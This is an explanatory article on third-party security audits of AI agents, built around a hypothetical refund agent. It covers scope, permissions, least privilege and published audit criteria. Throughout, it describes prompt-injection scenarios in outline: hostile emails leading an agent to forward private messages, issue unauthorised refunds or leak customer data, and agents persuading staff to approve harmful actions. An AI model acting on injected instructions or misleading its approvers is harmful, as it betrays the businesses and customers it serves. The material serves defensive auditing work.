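# Third-Party Security Audits of Deployed AI Agents

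## What a security audit of an AI agent is

A security audit of an AI agent examines evidence against criteria set in advance and ends in a written conclusion about how well an organisation has secured the agent and the systems it can reach. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. The audit is third-party if the auditor is independent of the agent's supplier and does not plan to use the agent. A market for such audits began to form in 2025, as companies gave agents access to customer records, email and payment systems.

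### An agent that can issue refunds

An online shop might let an agent handle its customer-service inbox. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and then either refunds the money or passes the case to an employee. To do this it calls tools, which are functions that other software makes available to it. One tool queries the order database, another sends email, and a third instructs the payment system. The model picks each call after reading what the last one returned, rather than following a sequence of steps written by the shop's programmers.

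"Agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, loosely defines it as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that offers audits and insurance for agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, more carefully distinguishes the agent from the agentic system, which is the agent together with its prompts, data, memory, tools, permissions, human approvals and hosting. The agentic system matters more for the shop, because the limit in the payment system determines whether a bad decision costs twenty dollars or twenty thousand, and that limit is not part of the model.

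A conventional refund form also takes text from strangers, but it only stores that text. A programmer's code decides whether to pay, and the customer's words don't change that code. Attackers have long entered database commands into badly built forms, but programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data through separate channels. A typical agent lacks this separation. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of text, and it may treat a sentence in the message as an instruction. Text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's own interface, and indirect when the agent reads it in a web page, document or tool result.

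Prompt injection is older than agents, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a successful attack can now end in an action. In its example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that direct the recipient's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The sender needs no password because the agent already has the permissions. The same injection might do little harm through an agent with a few narrow tools and a great deal through one with broad access to files and stored credentials, so an auditor has to look at what the agent is allowed to do as well as how easily someone can mislead it. Agents also make mistakes without an attacker, as when a shop's agent misreads the returns policy and refunds the wrong order.

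### Audits, tests and certificates

AIUC gives a hypothetical case close to the shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits for its task. An assessor first collects evidence that the controls exist, such as the configuration that authorises tools, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. The assessor then tests the agent by trying to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. The report sets out the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. AIUC leaves the decision whether to accept that risk to the company that runs the agent, not to the assessor or the tool's supplier.

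Testing is one source of evidence in an audit, although companies also buy tests separately. Sales material often uses "audit", "test" and related terms interchangeably, but they refer to work that answers different questions and produces different documents.

| Activity | Question | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | How far does this system meet the stated requirements? | A report with scope, evidence, findings and a conclusion |
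| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get in, and by what route? | A list of weaknesses, usually with severity and suggested repairs |
| Adversarial testing | What does the agent do when someone feeds it hostile or misleading input? | Test results, often including an attack success rate |
| Attestation | Who vouches that the system meets the requirements? | A formal statement |
| Certification | Does an independent body vouch for it against a published standard? | A certificate |
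| Accreditation | Is the auditor, tester or certifier competent and impartial? | A formal recognition of that body, for named activities |

The definitions of audit, attestation, certification and accreditation follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary. Under these definitions, an auditor must have the requirements before the audit starts. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find weaknesses. It needs only a target, permission and rules of engagement, and finding nothing does not show that the system meets any standard. Adversarial testing focuses more on how a system behaves than on breaking into it. Since a model may respond differently to the same input on different runs, testers tend to report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

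Attestation is the broadest of the formal terms. ISO/IEC uses it for any statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. A supplier's attestation about its own product is called a declaration, and an attestation by an independent body is called certification. Accreditation applies to the assessors themselves. CREST, for instance, accredits security-testing companies but does not certify the agents they test. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

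Accountants use "attestation" in their own sense, most commonly for a SOC 2 report, which assesses a service company's internal controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A vendor can receive a clean SOC 2 report even if nobody has tested whether its agent can be persuaded to issue a refund it shouldn't. For SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect clients' accounts, KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) advises companies to check carefully whether the control objectives "adequately address agent-specific risks".

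*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. If the vendor claims that its agent cannot refund more than 100 dollars without an employee's approval, an auditor can verify that claim. Determining whether the agent can still lose the shop a lot of money in refunds of 99 dollars requires evaluation, and an audit confined to the vendor's claims might not examine that risk.

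### The parties, and who counts as a third one

In the shop's case, the vendor is the company that built and sold the agent, and the shop is the deployer, the organisation that runs it. Before that, the shop was the buyer, and its procurement staff had to decide what evidence to ask for. The auditor examines the agentic system. A standard-setter writes the criteria, an accreditor vouches for the auditor, and an insurer agrees to cover certain losses and sets the price. One organisation can hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC expressly allows the owner of an assessment scheme to be an assessor under it.

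An auditor with access to only the vendor or only the deployer of an AI agent will miss some of the evidence, because each holds part of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agent vendors disclose, describes this split for Breeze, HubSpot's platform for building business agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use their agents, and customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

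Hiring an outsider is not enough to make an audit third-party. ISO/IEC classifies the work by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed:

- First-party work is done by the organisation that provides the thing or is itself under assessment. Self-assessment and internal audit belong here, and so does an audit by an outside consultant who acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control.
- Second-party work comes from someone with an interest in using the thing, such as a customer reviewing a supplier. It stays second-party if the customer sends an outside firm to do it.
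- Third-party work comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

If the shop hires a security firm to assess the vendor's agent on its behalf, the result is a customer's review, however expert the firm is. If the assessment instead covers how the shop configured the agent, the shop is the organisation under assessment, and a consultant working under its direction is doing first-party work. According to a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), third parties have no stake in the dealings between supplier and customer, but they do have a financial interest in the assessment.

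Large financial institutions add several layers of internal review before any external assessment. For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends that the team that owns the agent document its controls, a separate function challenge that account, and internal audit test whether the controls work. These are all first-party reviews. AIUC recommends an external assessor when the institution lacks the skill, independence or access to evidence, when the agent has substantial autonomy or authority, or when a law, supervisor or trading partner calls for one. AIUC sells such assessments, so it has an incentive to make this list broad, though most small deployers probably do meet the first condition.

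### How the work emerged, and who asks for it

Government institutes were running joint tests of AI systems before a commercial market for agent audits took shape. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an international network of these institutes held exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third on agents, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The exercises were meant to develop common testing practice and did not audit any company's deployment. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also published in February 2025, was the first public database of deployed agents. It found that developers wrote freely about capabilities but gave limited information about safety and risk management.

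A commercial offer followed within months, when AIUC launched on 23 July 2025 with 15 million dollars of seed funding and three linked products: a standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits, and liability insurance. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company modelled its ambitions on SOC 2, which had given startups a way to signal trustworthiness to corporate buyers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed programme for third-party audits of the developers of the most capable models. They excluded companies that only deploy such models, but claimed that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Few agent audits could meet that condition at present, and they also called for separate assessments at the deployment level.

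Three groups have reasons to ask for security audits of AI agents. Procurement teams want a shared assessment because most of them cannot investigate an agent themselves. Insurers need comparable data to price a policy, and Brundage and colleagues report that some have excluded AI-related harm altogether because they lack it. AIUC's chief executive told Goldman that agents that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, much as a car with airbags does. Financial supervisors approach audits as part of risk management. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices, as AIUC summarises them, call for independent assessment in proportion to risk and discuss audit rights, pooled audits and certification, but do not require an outside auditor in every case.

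The strength of this demand is hard to judge because much of the public case for it comes from people who would supply the audits. AIUC told Goldman in 2025 that it was working with several enterprise customers and insurance partners but named none of them. Two of its staff also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, along with many others.

### How common outside testing is

The best available count of deployed AI agents comes from the second edition of the AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.), which lists 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as of 31 December 2025. Each had to act with some autonomy, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that works with little configuration, and either attract substantial public interest or come from an important developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications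 with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for business workflows.

For the paper, seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They ran no tests of their own. Vendors had four weeks to correct the entries; 23% replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. They list documented testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four are in neither published count. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must be one of these four, because the researchers found something to enter in all eight of its safety fields. Its third-party testing entry cites a red-teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in the documentation for the underlying model. Evidence about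 a model is much less than an audit of an agent, so even the seven entries that are not blank probably overstate how much outside scrutiny the agents themselves had received.

The field also leaves out general compliance audits, which are much more common. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, while very few had been tested by a named outsider. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. Business platforms, the category nearest to the shop's refund agent, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 44% for chat applications. A buyer may also learn little from a disclosed test. The firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test on HubSpot's Breeze, but the researchers found no published method or results.

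These figures measure public disclosure, so "None found" in the Index means only that the researchers found nothing public. A vendor may well show a test report to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The sample also omits agents that companies run only internally and agents built for a single trade or task, such as a refund agent sold solely for customer service. The figures would also miss any audit that a deployer commissioned of its own set-up and kept private.

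## Scope: which system the audit covers

An audit's conclusions apply only to the system described in its scope statement. When an auditor reports that a refund agent's controls work, that statement identifies the agent, its configuration, its tools and the period under review. The University of York's *1.1.1 Defining system scope*, which gives guidance on robots and other autonomous systems, explains that the assurance process will not consider anything outside the system definition, so someone else has to take responsibility for it. Similarly, an accountant's SOC 2 opinion covers only the controls in scope over a stated period, as Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains.

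The scope of an agent audit is hard to define because several companies control parts of the system. The model provider can update the model, the vendor can rewrite the agent's instructions, and the deployer can connect it to new data, all without changing the agent's code. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which configuration was tested. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI evaluations in general and proposes a standard card that reports an evaluation's context along with its results.

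### What a scope statement has to fix

AIUC's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board lists the parts of an agentic system that an assessment may need to include. The table applies most of that list to the online shop's refund agent, with invented entries. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message.

| Element | Entry for the refund agent | Why it matters |
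|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version and its safety settings | Another version may respond differently to the same email |
| System prompt | The full text, with a date | A small edit can change which refunds the agent grants |
| Data sources | Order database, returns policy, customer emails | Emails let strangers put text in front of the model |
| Memory | Notes kept between conversations, if any | Text from one customer could influence another's case |
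| Tools | Order lookup, email, refunds | Each tool adds something an attacker could make the agent do |
| Identities and permissions | The account the agent uses, and its rights | The account may have rights that the agent's task doesn't need |
| Sub-agents | A separate agent that checks for fraud | It may follow different rules |
| Human approval points | An employee approves refunds above 100 dollars | The control depends on that employee's attention |
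| Limits | 100 dollars per refund, 50 refunds a day | Together they cap the daily loss |
| Hosting | The live system, on the vendor's cloud | A test copy may lack the live system's connections |

AIUC also includes monitoring, incident response, recovery and relevant outside suppliers.

Sub-agents require a further decision because, as the York guidance notes, someone has to decide whether to treat interacting systems as separate or assess them as a whole. If another company supplies the shop's fraud-checking agent, the auditor may have no access to it and leave it out. The audit can then show that the refund agent sends each request to the fraud check and follows the result, but not that the result is correct.

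### Why a test of the model does not cover the agent

When a buyer asks about an agent, the vendor may offer test results for the underlying model. The outside test that the AI Agent Index lists for Claude Code, for example, is a test of the model. AIUC holds that assessing only the model cannot show whether the configured deployment is properly controlled.

Suppose two shops use the same model, and in laboratory tests, one in a hundred prompt injection attempts against it succeeds. The first shop's agent can only look up orders and draft replies for an employee to send. The second shop's agent can refund up to 500 dollars without approval. A successful attack leaves the first shop with an odd draft and costs the second up to 500 dollars. The success rate at either shop may also differ from the laboratory's, because each shop adds its own prompt, data and filters to the model.

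Model-level evidence is still useful as an input to a buyer's checks, which is how AIUC treats it. Its AIUC-1 standard lists the model developer's test results as evidence on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is sensible because those risks depend heavily on the model's knowledge and capabilities. However, no test of the model can show whether a refund limit works, because the limit exists only in the shop's configuration.

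### The operating envelope and material change

A list of components leaves out what the agent is allowed to do with them. The shop's payment tool may be able to send any sum to any account, while the shop wants it to refund no more than 100 dollars, and only to the card that paid for the order. AIUC calls the boundary of authorised use the operating envelope. It covers the agent's approved goals, tasks and users, the data and tools it may use, the parties it may deal with and the actions it may take. It also includes the limits, approvals, monitoring and escalation rules that apply.

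An auditor can test an envelope more easily if it contains numbers. AIUC suggests indicators for tracking risk across the financial sector, such as the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, the sensitivity of the records it can reach, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. The same figures would be useful in a scope statement.

The envelope also helps to show when an audit has gone out of date. AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk or importance of the use, the effectiveness of a control, the approved envelope or an earlier audit conclusion. The deployer doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. AIUC's list of triggers for reassessment, which it does not present as complete, includes changes to:

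- the model, its version, its provider, its fine-tuning or its safety settings
- prompts, guardrails, data sources and memory
- tools, connected systems and the ability to run code or communicate externally
- identities, permissions, transaction authority, autonomy and approval thresholds
- monitoring, logging, recovery and human oversight
- hosting, the supply chain and critical outside suppliers
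- the scale, location, customers or purpose of the deployment
- the threat environment, or what people know about the agent after an incident, a near miss, a fall in performance or the discovery of a new capability

Because of the last item, an audit conclusion can go out of date while the agent itself stays exactly the same.

After a material change, AIUC wants the deployer to work out which risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals it affects. A targeted reassessment is usually enough if the deployer can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the change takes the agent outside its envelope, the deployer should reconsider whether to use it before expanding its use. AIUC suggests recording the assessed configuration, the envelope, the version of the criteria, the dates and scope of tests, open findings, an accountable owner and the current status, such as "restricted" or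 "due for reassessment".

It is hard to show that a prompt change leaves the rest of the system unaffected, because a model processes its whole prompt together. A new sentence about holiday returns could weaken an older rule about checking order numbers. Under AIUC's definition, the deployer judges whether the rest is unaffected.

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is less demanding on this point than its advice to the Board. It requires a company to define which changes need approval. It lists model selection, material edits to the main prompt, guardrails, user workflow and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in evaluation scores. It doesn't list new tools or permissions, although a company might count them as workflow changes. The 10% threshold used as an example could also miss serious changes, since an agent could become much easier to hijack while its overall score barely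 moved.

### Who decides what counts as the agent

Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 leaves "AI agent" undefined, so vendors can decide what the term covers and which products to submit. He adds that they can also choose which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. A vendor could certify an agent that only answers questions and display the certificate beside a product line that also issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is listed only as "the agent", he warns, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses.

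Companies choose their own scope under older schemes too. Zeltser traces the problem to SOC 2, and Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* describes how companies define their own system for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. But those schemes limit the choice. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report, which it is now revising, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). For ISO/IEC 42001, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, requires the certifier to keep authority over expanding or reducing the certificate's scope.

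AIUC has said more about scope since Zeltser wrote. By July 2026, it was scoping audits by an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context to decide which requirements apply. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page on ai-era.pages.dev, dates a scoping questionnaire about capabilities to the first quarter of 2026. AIUC's response to the Board also proposes a definition of an AI agent.

Auditors also help set the scope. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a first phase in which the audit firm and its client define the product or agent and review its architecture. Schellman, the first firm authorised to assess against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

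This answers about half of the objection. Scoping by capability should make it harder to skip tests for things the certified agent can do. If it calls tools, for instance, the requirements on tool calls should apply. But AIUC offered its definition of the term for the Board's glossary, and the requirements and controls in the 15 July release of AIUC-1 still do not define it. The detailed list of system parts is advice for financial institutions rather than a condition of certification. Starting with the riskiest agent is only a custom, so a vendor may still be able to certify its safest one. AIUC reviews the assessment materials before it issues a certificate and could presumably refuse a scope it found too narrow, but the July controls set no minimum scope.

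A new joint certification from AICPA and AIUC might narrow the gap. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that it had launched, and *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. If the SOC 2 description criteria apply to the joint certification, buyers should get a fuller account of the system. But those criteria concern a company's information system and may not require a list of one agent's tools. For now, buyers can use AIUC's list and ask the vendor for an entry under each heading.

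### When a certified agent changes

Suppose a vendor obtains an AIUC-1 certificate for a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders and drafts replies. *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, a company that sells such an agent, describes the certificate as applying to a specific AI system or product scope. The certificate lasts 12 months if technical tests take place at least every three months. Now suppose that in the fourth month, a shop connects its copy of the agent to a payment tool.

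The certificate still applies to the agent that the auditor examined, but the shop now runs a different agentic system. The shop can still rely on the evidence about, say, the vendor's data storage, but it has no evidence about refunds and has to reconsider the old findings on prompt injection. An auditor might have rated a successful injection as minor when the worst outcome was a strange draft, but the same weakness could now cost the shop money. Testing only the payment tool would therefore not be enough.

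The shop made this change, so the shop has to notice it. AIUC holds that each financial institution should assess its own configured use and remains accountable for the results, and the same reasoning applies to a shop. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) similarly makes the AI customer responsible for controls within its own organisation. But a small shop may never have seen the scope statement, and AIUC-1 does not require the vendor to document which security duties belong to the platform and which to the deployer. The vendor deserves more of the blame if it supplied a ready-made payment connector, because it could have foreseen this use and included it in the scope.

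Suppose instead that the shop changes nothing and the model provider updates the model. Every agent that uses it may start to behave differently on the same day, and the shop will probably not know why. Controls outside the model still hold, so a payment system that rejects refunds above 100 dollars will reject them whichever model makes the request. But the old results on how the agent handles hostile text, chooses tools or sticks to the facts may no longer apply.

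The vendor is better placed to notice a change to the model. If the vendor chose the new version, AIUC-1 requires it to test and approve the change before deployment. If the provider altered the model without changing its name, the vendor might learn of the change only from its own monitoring or the next quarterly test, which could be almost three months away.

Some certifiers require certificate holders to report changes. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare accreditation body AACI, requires certified organisations to report anything that may affect the scope, and AACI then reviews the impact. The AIUC-1 controls require internal approval and supporting evidence but don't require notice to AIUC or the auditor, though a certification contract could. AIUC does recommend that providers give more consistent notice of changes, and it lists notification duties among the evidence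 that a deployer of a high-risk agent might keep. The shop will hear of a model update in time only if the provider tells the vendor and the vendor tells the shop, and the surest way to get both notices is to require them in the contracts.

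## Reviewing the agent's tools and permissions

A permission review compares what an agent can do with what its task requires. The scope statement lists the agent's tools and accounts, and the auditor checks whether the agent needs all of them and what prevents their misuse. In the shop's case, the account the agent uses to look up orders might also be able to change them, or the 100-dollar refund limit might exist only as a sentence in the system prompt. If a hostile email gets past the agent's other defences, such gaps determine how much the shop loses.

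### Least privilege

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access the job requires. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses, advises developers to run code with the lowest privileges its tasks allow and, where possible, to create a separate account for a single task. An attacker who takes over the program then doesn't immediately gain access to the rest of the system. A database application, for instance, rarely needs to run as the database administrator.

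Limiting access to what a task requires is harder with an agent because nobody knows in advance exactly what it will do. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, from a company that sells identity software, contrasts agents with service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. A service account that runs a scheduled task needs access only for that task, and the task seldom changes. An agent chooses its tools, their order and their parameters as it works, partly based on text it has just retrieved. A shop can't predict which orders its agent will need tomorrow, so the easy solution is to let it read all of them.

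Many agents also use a person's credentials. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* gives the example of a vice-president of finance who wants an agent to check the day's meetings. The simplest way is to give the agent her access token, a digital credential, but the agent can then read all her email, change her calendar and open every document in her online storage. Companies accept that an executive has more access than any single task requires because they trust her not to obey instructions in a stranger's email. They have much less reason to trust an agent this way.

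An agent's permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that role is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wide write access instead of redesigning the role.

OWASP, a security community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the resulting weakness "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes this weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The shop's agent would have too much functionality if it had a tool for deleting orders, and too much autonomy if it could refund any sum without an employee. OWASP's example of excessive permissions is a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's.

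Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to third in 2026. Only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information rank higher, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking for the new edition against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, said in the announcement that the experts' ranking and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency.

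### What the auditor asks for

The published criteria for a permission review are scattered. The July 2026 version of AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, divides each requirement into controls that a company should have and others that it may add. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives auditors steps for examining companies that build AI applications, including agent vendors. The table applies both documents to the refund agent, with invented examples of evidence.

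| Step | Evidence | AIUC-1 | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of tools and connections, compared with the live configuration | B006 | AIS-11, AIS-13 |
| Identity | The account behind each call; a refused request for another customer's order | A003, B007, B008 | IAM-12, IAM-18 |
| Actions and parameters | The code that compares a refund with the order; a rejected mismatch | D003 | AIS-11 |
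| Rate and value limits | The payment system's settings; a rejected refund above the limit | D003 | AIS-08 |
| Human approval | The approval rule; records of approvals and refusals | D003, optional | AIS-11 |
| Revocation | A demonstration that the agent's credentials stop working | B007 and B008, in part | IAM-07 |

**Inventory.** A vendor's own list of tools may be incomplete, so the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor check it against product documentation, architecture diagrams and user permissions, then sort the tools by risk and examine a sample. The list should include connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Whoever runs an MCP server can change the tools it offers after the connection has been approved. AIUC-1 requires companies to restrict agents to approved services and MCP servers, but monitoring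 tool definitions for unauthorised changes is only a supplementary control.

The auditor also needs to see how new tools reach the agent. Amazon Web Services sells a gateway that connects agents to tools. Any agent that reaches the gateway can use a newly added tool immediately, unless the customer has set a policy that denies access by default. A correct list of the agent's tools could therefore be wrong a day later, even if no one has changed the agent.

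The Cloud Security Alliance's control IAM-18 restricts agents to the tools necessary for their task, but its six audit steps cover written policies, staff access to the agent's settings, separation of duties, stored credentials, logs and emergency overrides. An auditor could complete all six without asking whether the agent needs each tool, for example, whether a refund agent needs to be able to delete orders. The Alliance also wants deployers to base approvals of agent tools on documented risk assessments, which are a better place to raise the question.

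The auditor has to establish whose authority each tool call uses. Microsoft reports that teams often cannot say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mixture. If several agents share one account, investigators may not be able to tell which one made a call, and the shop can't disable one without disabling the others. The auditor can trace a few calls from the agent to the database and payment system, and check that each system independently verifies the caller's rights.

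AIUC-1 requires limits on an agent's access to data (A003) and authentication on its connections (B008), but it makes a unique identity for each agent optional. This seems inconsistent with AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board, where the first item in its proposed profile for agents is a unique, attributable identity with no more access than the task requires. The Cloud Security Alliance has a control on unique identities (IAM-12), but the control's audit steps are about human users.

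People's permissions also matter because an employee who can add a tool can expand what the agent can do. Requirement B007 restricts who may change an AI system's behaviour, tools and models, and calls for reviewing those rights at least quarterly. The Cloud Security Alliance sets a minimum of one access review a year, plus reviews after significant changes.

**Actions and parameters.** Approving a tool should not mean approving everything it can do. D003 requires companies to allow calls only to approved functions and to validate each call's parameters before it runs. Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls*, part of a general catalogue of security controls, lists access controls and checks on the format of each call. A format check can confirm that the refund amount is a number, but the shop also needs a rule that compares the amount with what the customer paid.

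A permission check's location matters more than its wording. AWS considers prompt instructions alone insufficient for authorisation, because hostile text can manipulate a prompt, and recommends a deterministic check outside the model before the tool runs. A line in the system prompt that forbids refunds above 100 dollars is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't issue them. The auditor should ask for the code or configuration that enforces the limit and watch it reject a refund above that amount.

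**Rate and value limits.** D003 also requires rate limits and transaction caps but sets no figures. If an agent is limited to 50 refunds a day of up to 100 dollars each, an attacker who hijacks it can make it pay out at most 5,000 dollars a day. These limits hold even if every safeguard in the model fails, but they do little to protect confidentiality, since a single email can contain a whole customer list.

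**Human approval.** AIUC-1 makes human approval of sensitive tool calls optional. This is defensible, because an agent that needs permission for everything saves little work, and AIUC presents approval as one possible control alongside limits and monitoring. But if a company relies on approval, the auditor has to examine how it works in practice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists among the main risks that an agent's confident explanation will persuade a person to approve a harmful action. An employee who sees the order, the amount and the customer's original message can judge a refund better than one who sees only the agent's summary. The auditor should also check the approval records. If employees approved all 2,000 refund requests last month, the auditor should find out whether they read the requests before approving them.

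**Revocation.** The shop must be able to take the agent's access away quickly. Microsoft recommends having a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and regularly practicing how to use it and how to reverse the agent's mistakes. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on revocation, IAM-07, calls for procedures and records of prompt action, though it is written mostly for departing or reassigned employees.

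AIUC-1 has little on pausing an agent or revoking its access. B007's access reviews cover people, B008 mentions replacing long-lived credentials only as an example, and a separate requirement for incident plans mentions the ability to freeze the system, also as an example. AIUC's advice to the Board goes further, calling for staff to test whether they can pause the agent or revoke its access. An auditor should ask to see this test whichever criteria apply, because a written procedure doesn't show that a revoked token stops working.

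### The unauthorised refund, from risk to decision

AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund connects these criteria to specific controls. The figures and findings below are invented.

The auditor starts with the configuration that authorises tools and validates calls (control D003.1). Under this configuration, the agent may use the payment system's refund function but not its transfer function. The transaction limits (D003.2) match those in the scope statement. The auditor then checks records of past tool calls (D003.3) to see whether the limits worked during the review period. The shop also requires an employee to approve larger refunds, so the auditor examines that requirement under D003.4, which is optional.

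AIUC-1 requires an independent test of the agent's tool calls (D004.1) at least every three months. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the requirement on the outside site myctrl.tools, marks the test as mandatory. AppSec Labs, a security-testing firm, asks its clients for a list of tools, accounts at more than one privilege level and a view of the calls the model actually makes. It also asks for a non-production environment, because a successful test causes real actions. This is sensible, but the auditor must then confirm that the test environment has the same permissions as the live system.

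Before the test, the parties need to agree on what counts as a pass. One unauthorised refund above the 100-dollar limit should be enough to fail, because ordinary code enforces the limit and should do so every time. For the model's judgement about which customers deserve a refund, it makes more sense to set an acceptable error rate.

Suppose the payment system blocks every refund above the limit but lets the agent refund the same order twice. The shop adds a check on the total refunded for each order, and the tester repeats the test and confirms that the second refund is blocked. A manipulated agent could still approve up to 5,000 dollars a day in refunds for customers who don't qualify. The auditor reports this as residual risk, along with the original finding, the repair and any conditions, such as an alert after 20 refunds in an hour.

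The shop then decides whether to accept that risk. A large retailer might accept it, while a small shop that normally makes five refunds a day could lower the cap to ten and reduce the possible daily loss to 1,000 dollars. The right choice depends on the shop's finances and volume of returns, so AIUC has good reason to leave the decision to the deployer.

### When acceptable tools are dangerous together

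An agent can pass a tool-by-tool review and still have a serious weakness in how its tools combine. The refund agent reads the order database, receives emails from strangers and sends replies. It needs all of these abilities, and none looks alarming alone. But a hostile email could get it to look up other customers' orders and send their details to the attacker. The refund limits wouldn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't involve a refund.

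In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An auditor can mark each tool for these three properties and check whether the agent as a whole has all of them, instead of imagining every possible sequence of calls. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and many more longer chains. The marking needs some care, because even a tool that only opens web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

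Removing any one of these abilities would make the refund agent useless, but the shop could restrict the order tool to orders that belong to the customer whose message the agent is handling, and the email tool to the address on that order. If software outside the model enforces both rules, a stranger's message can no longer cause the agent to email him someone else's details. The auditor would then test the two restrictions together.

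The trifecta concept is also limited to data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds may lose money even if it has no access to private records. A review built only around the trifecta would miss the risk in AIUC's own example.

Published guidance covers the combination problem, but the audit criteria address it only weakly. Microsoft warns that connections to a company's email, documents, support tickets and code can each seem harmless but together give an agent far more power, and it recommends tools that analyse permissions in aggregate. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors sort tools by their access to sensitive data and their need for network connections. This provides much of the information needed to spot dangerous combinations, but each tool is sorted individually. The nearest controls in AIUC-1 are separation of duties across systems and human approval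 for multi-step tool calls (A003 and D003), and both are optional. A quarterly test might still expose a dangerous combination if the tester tries the right sequence.

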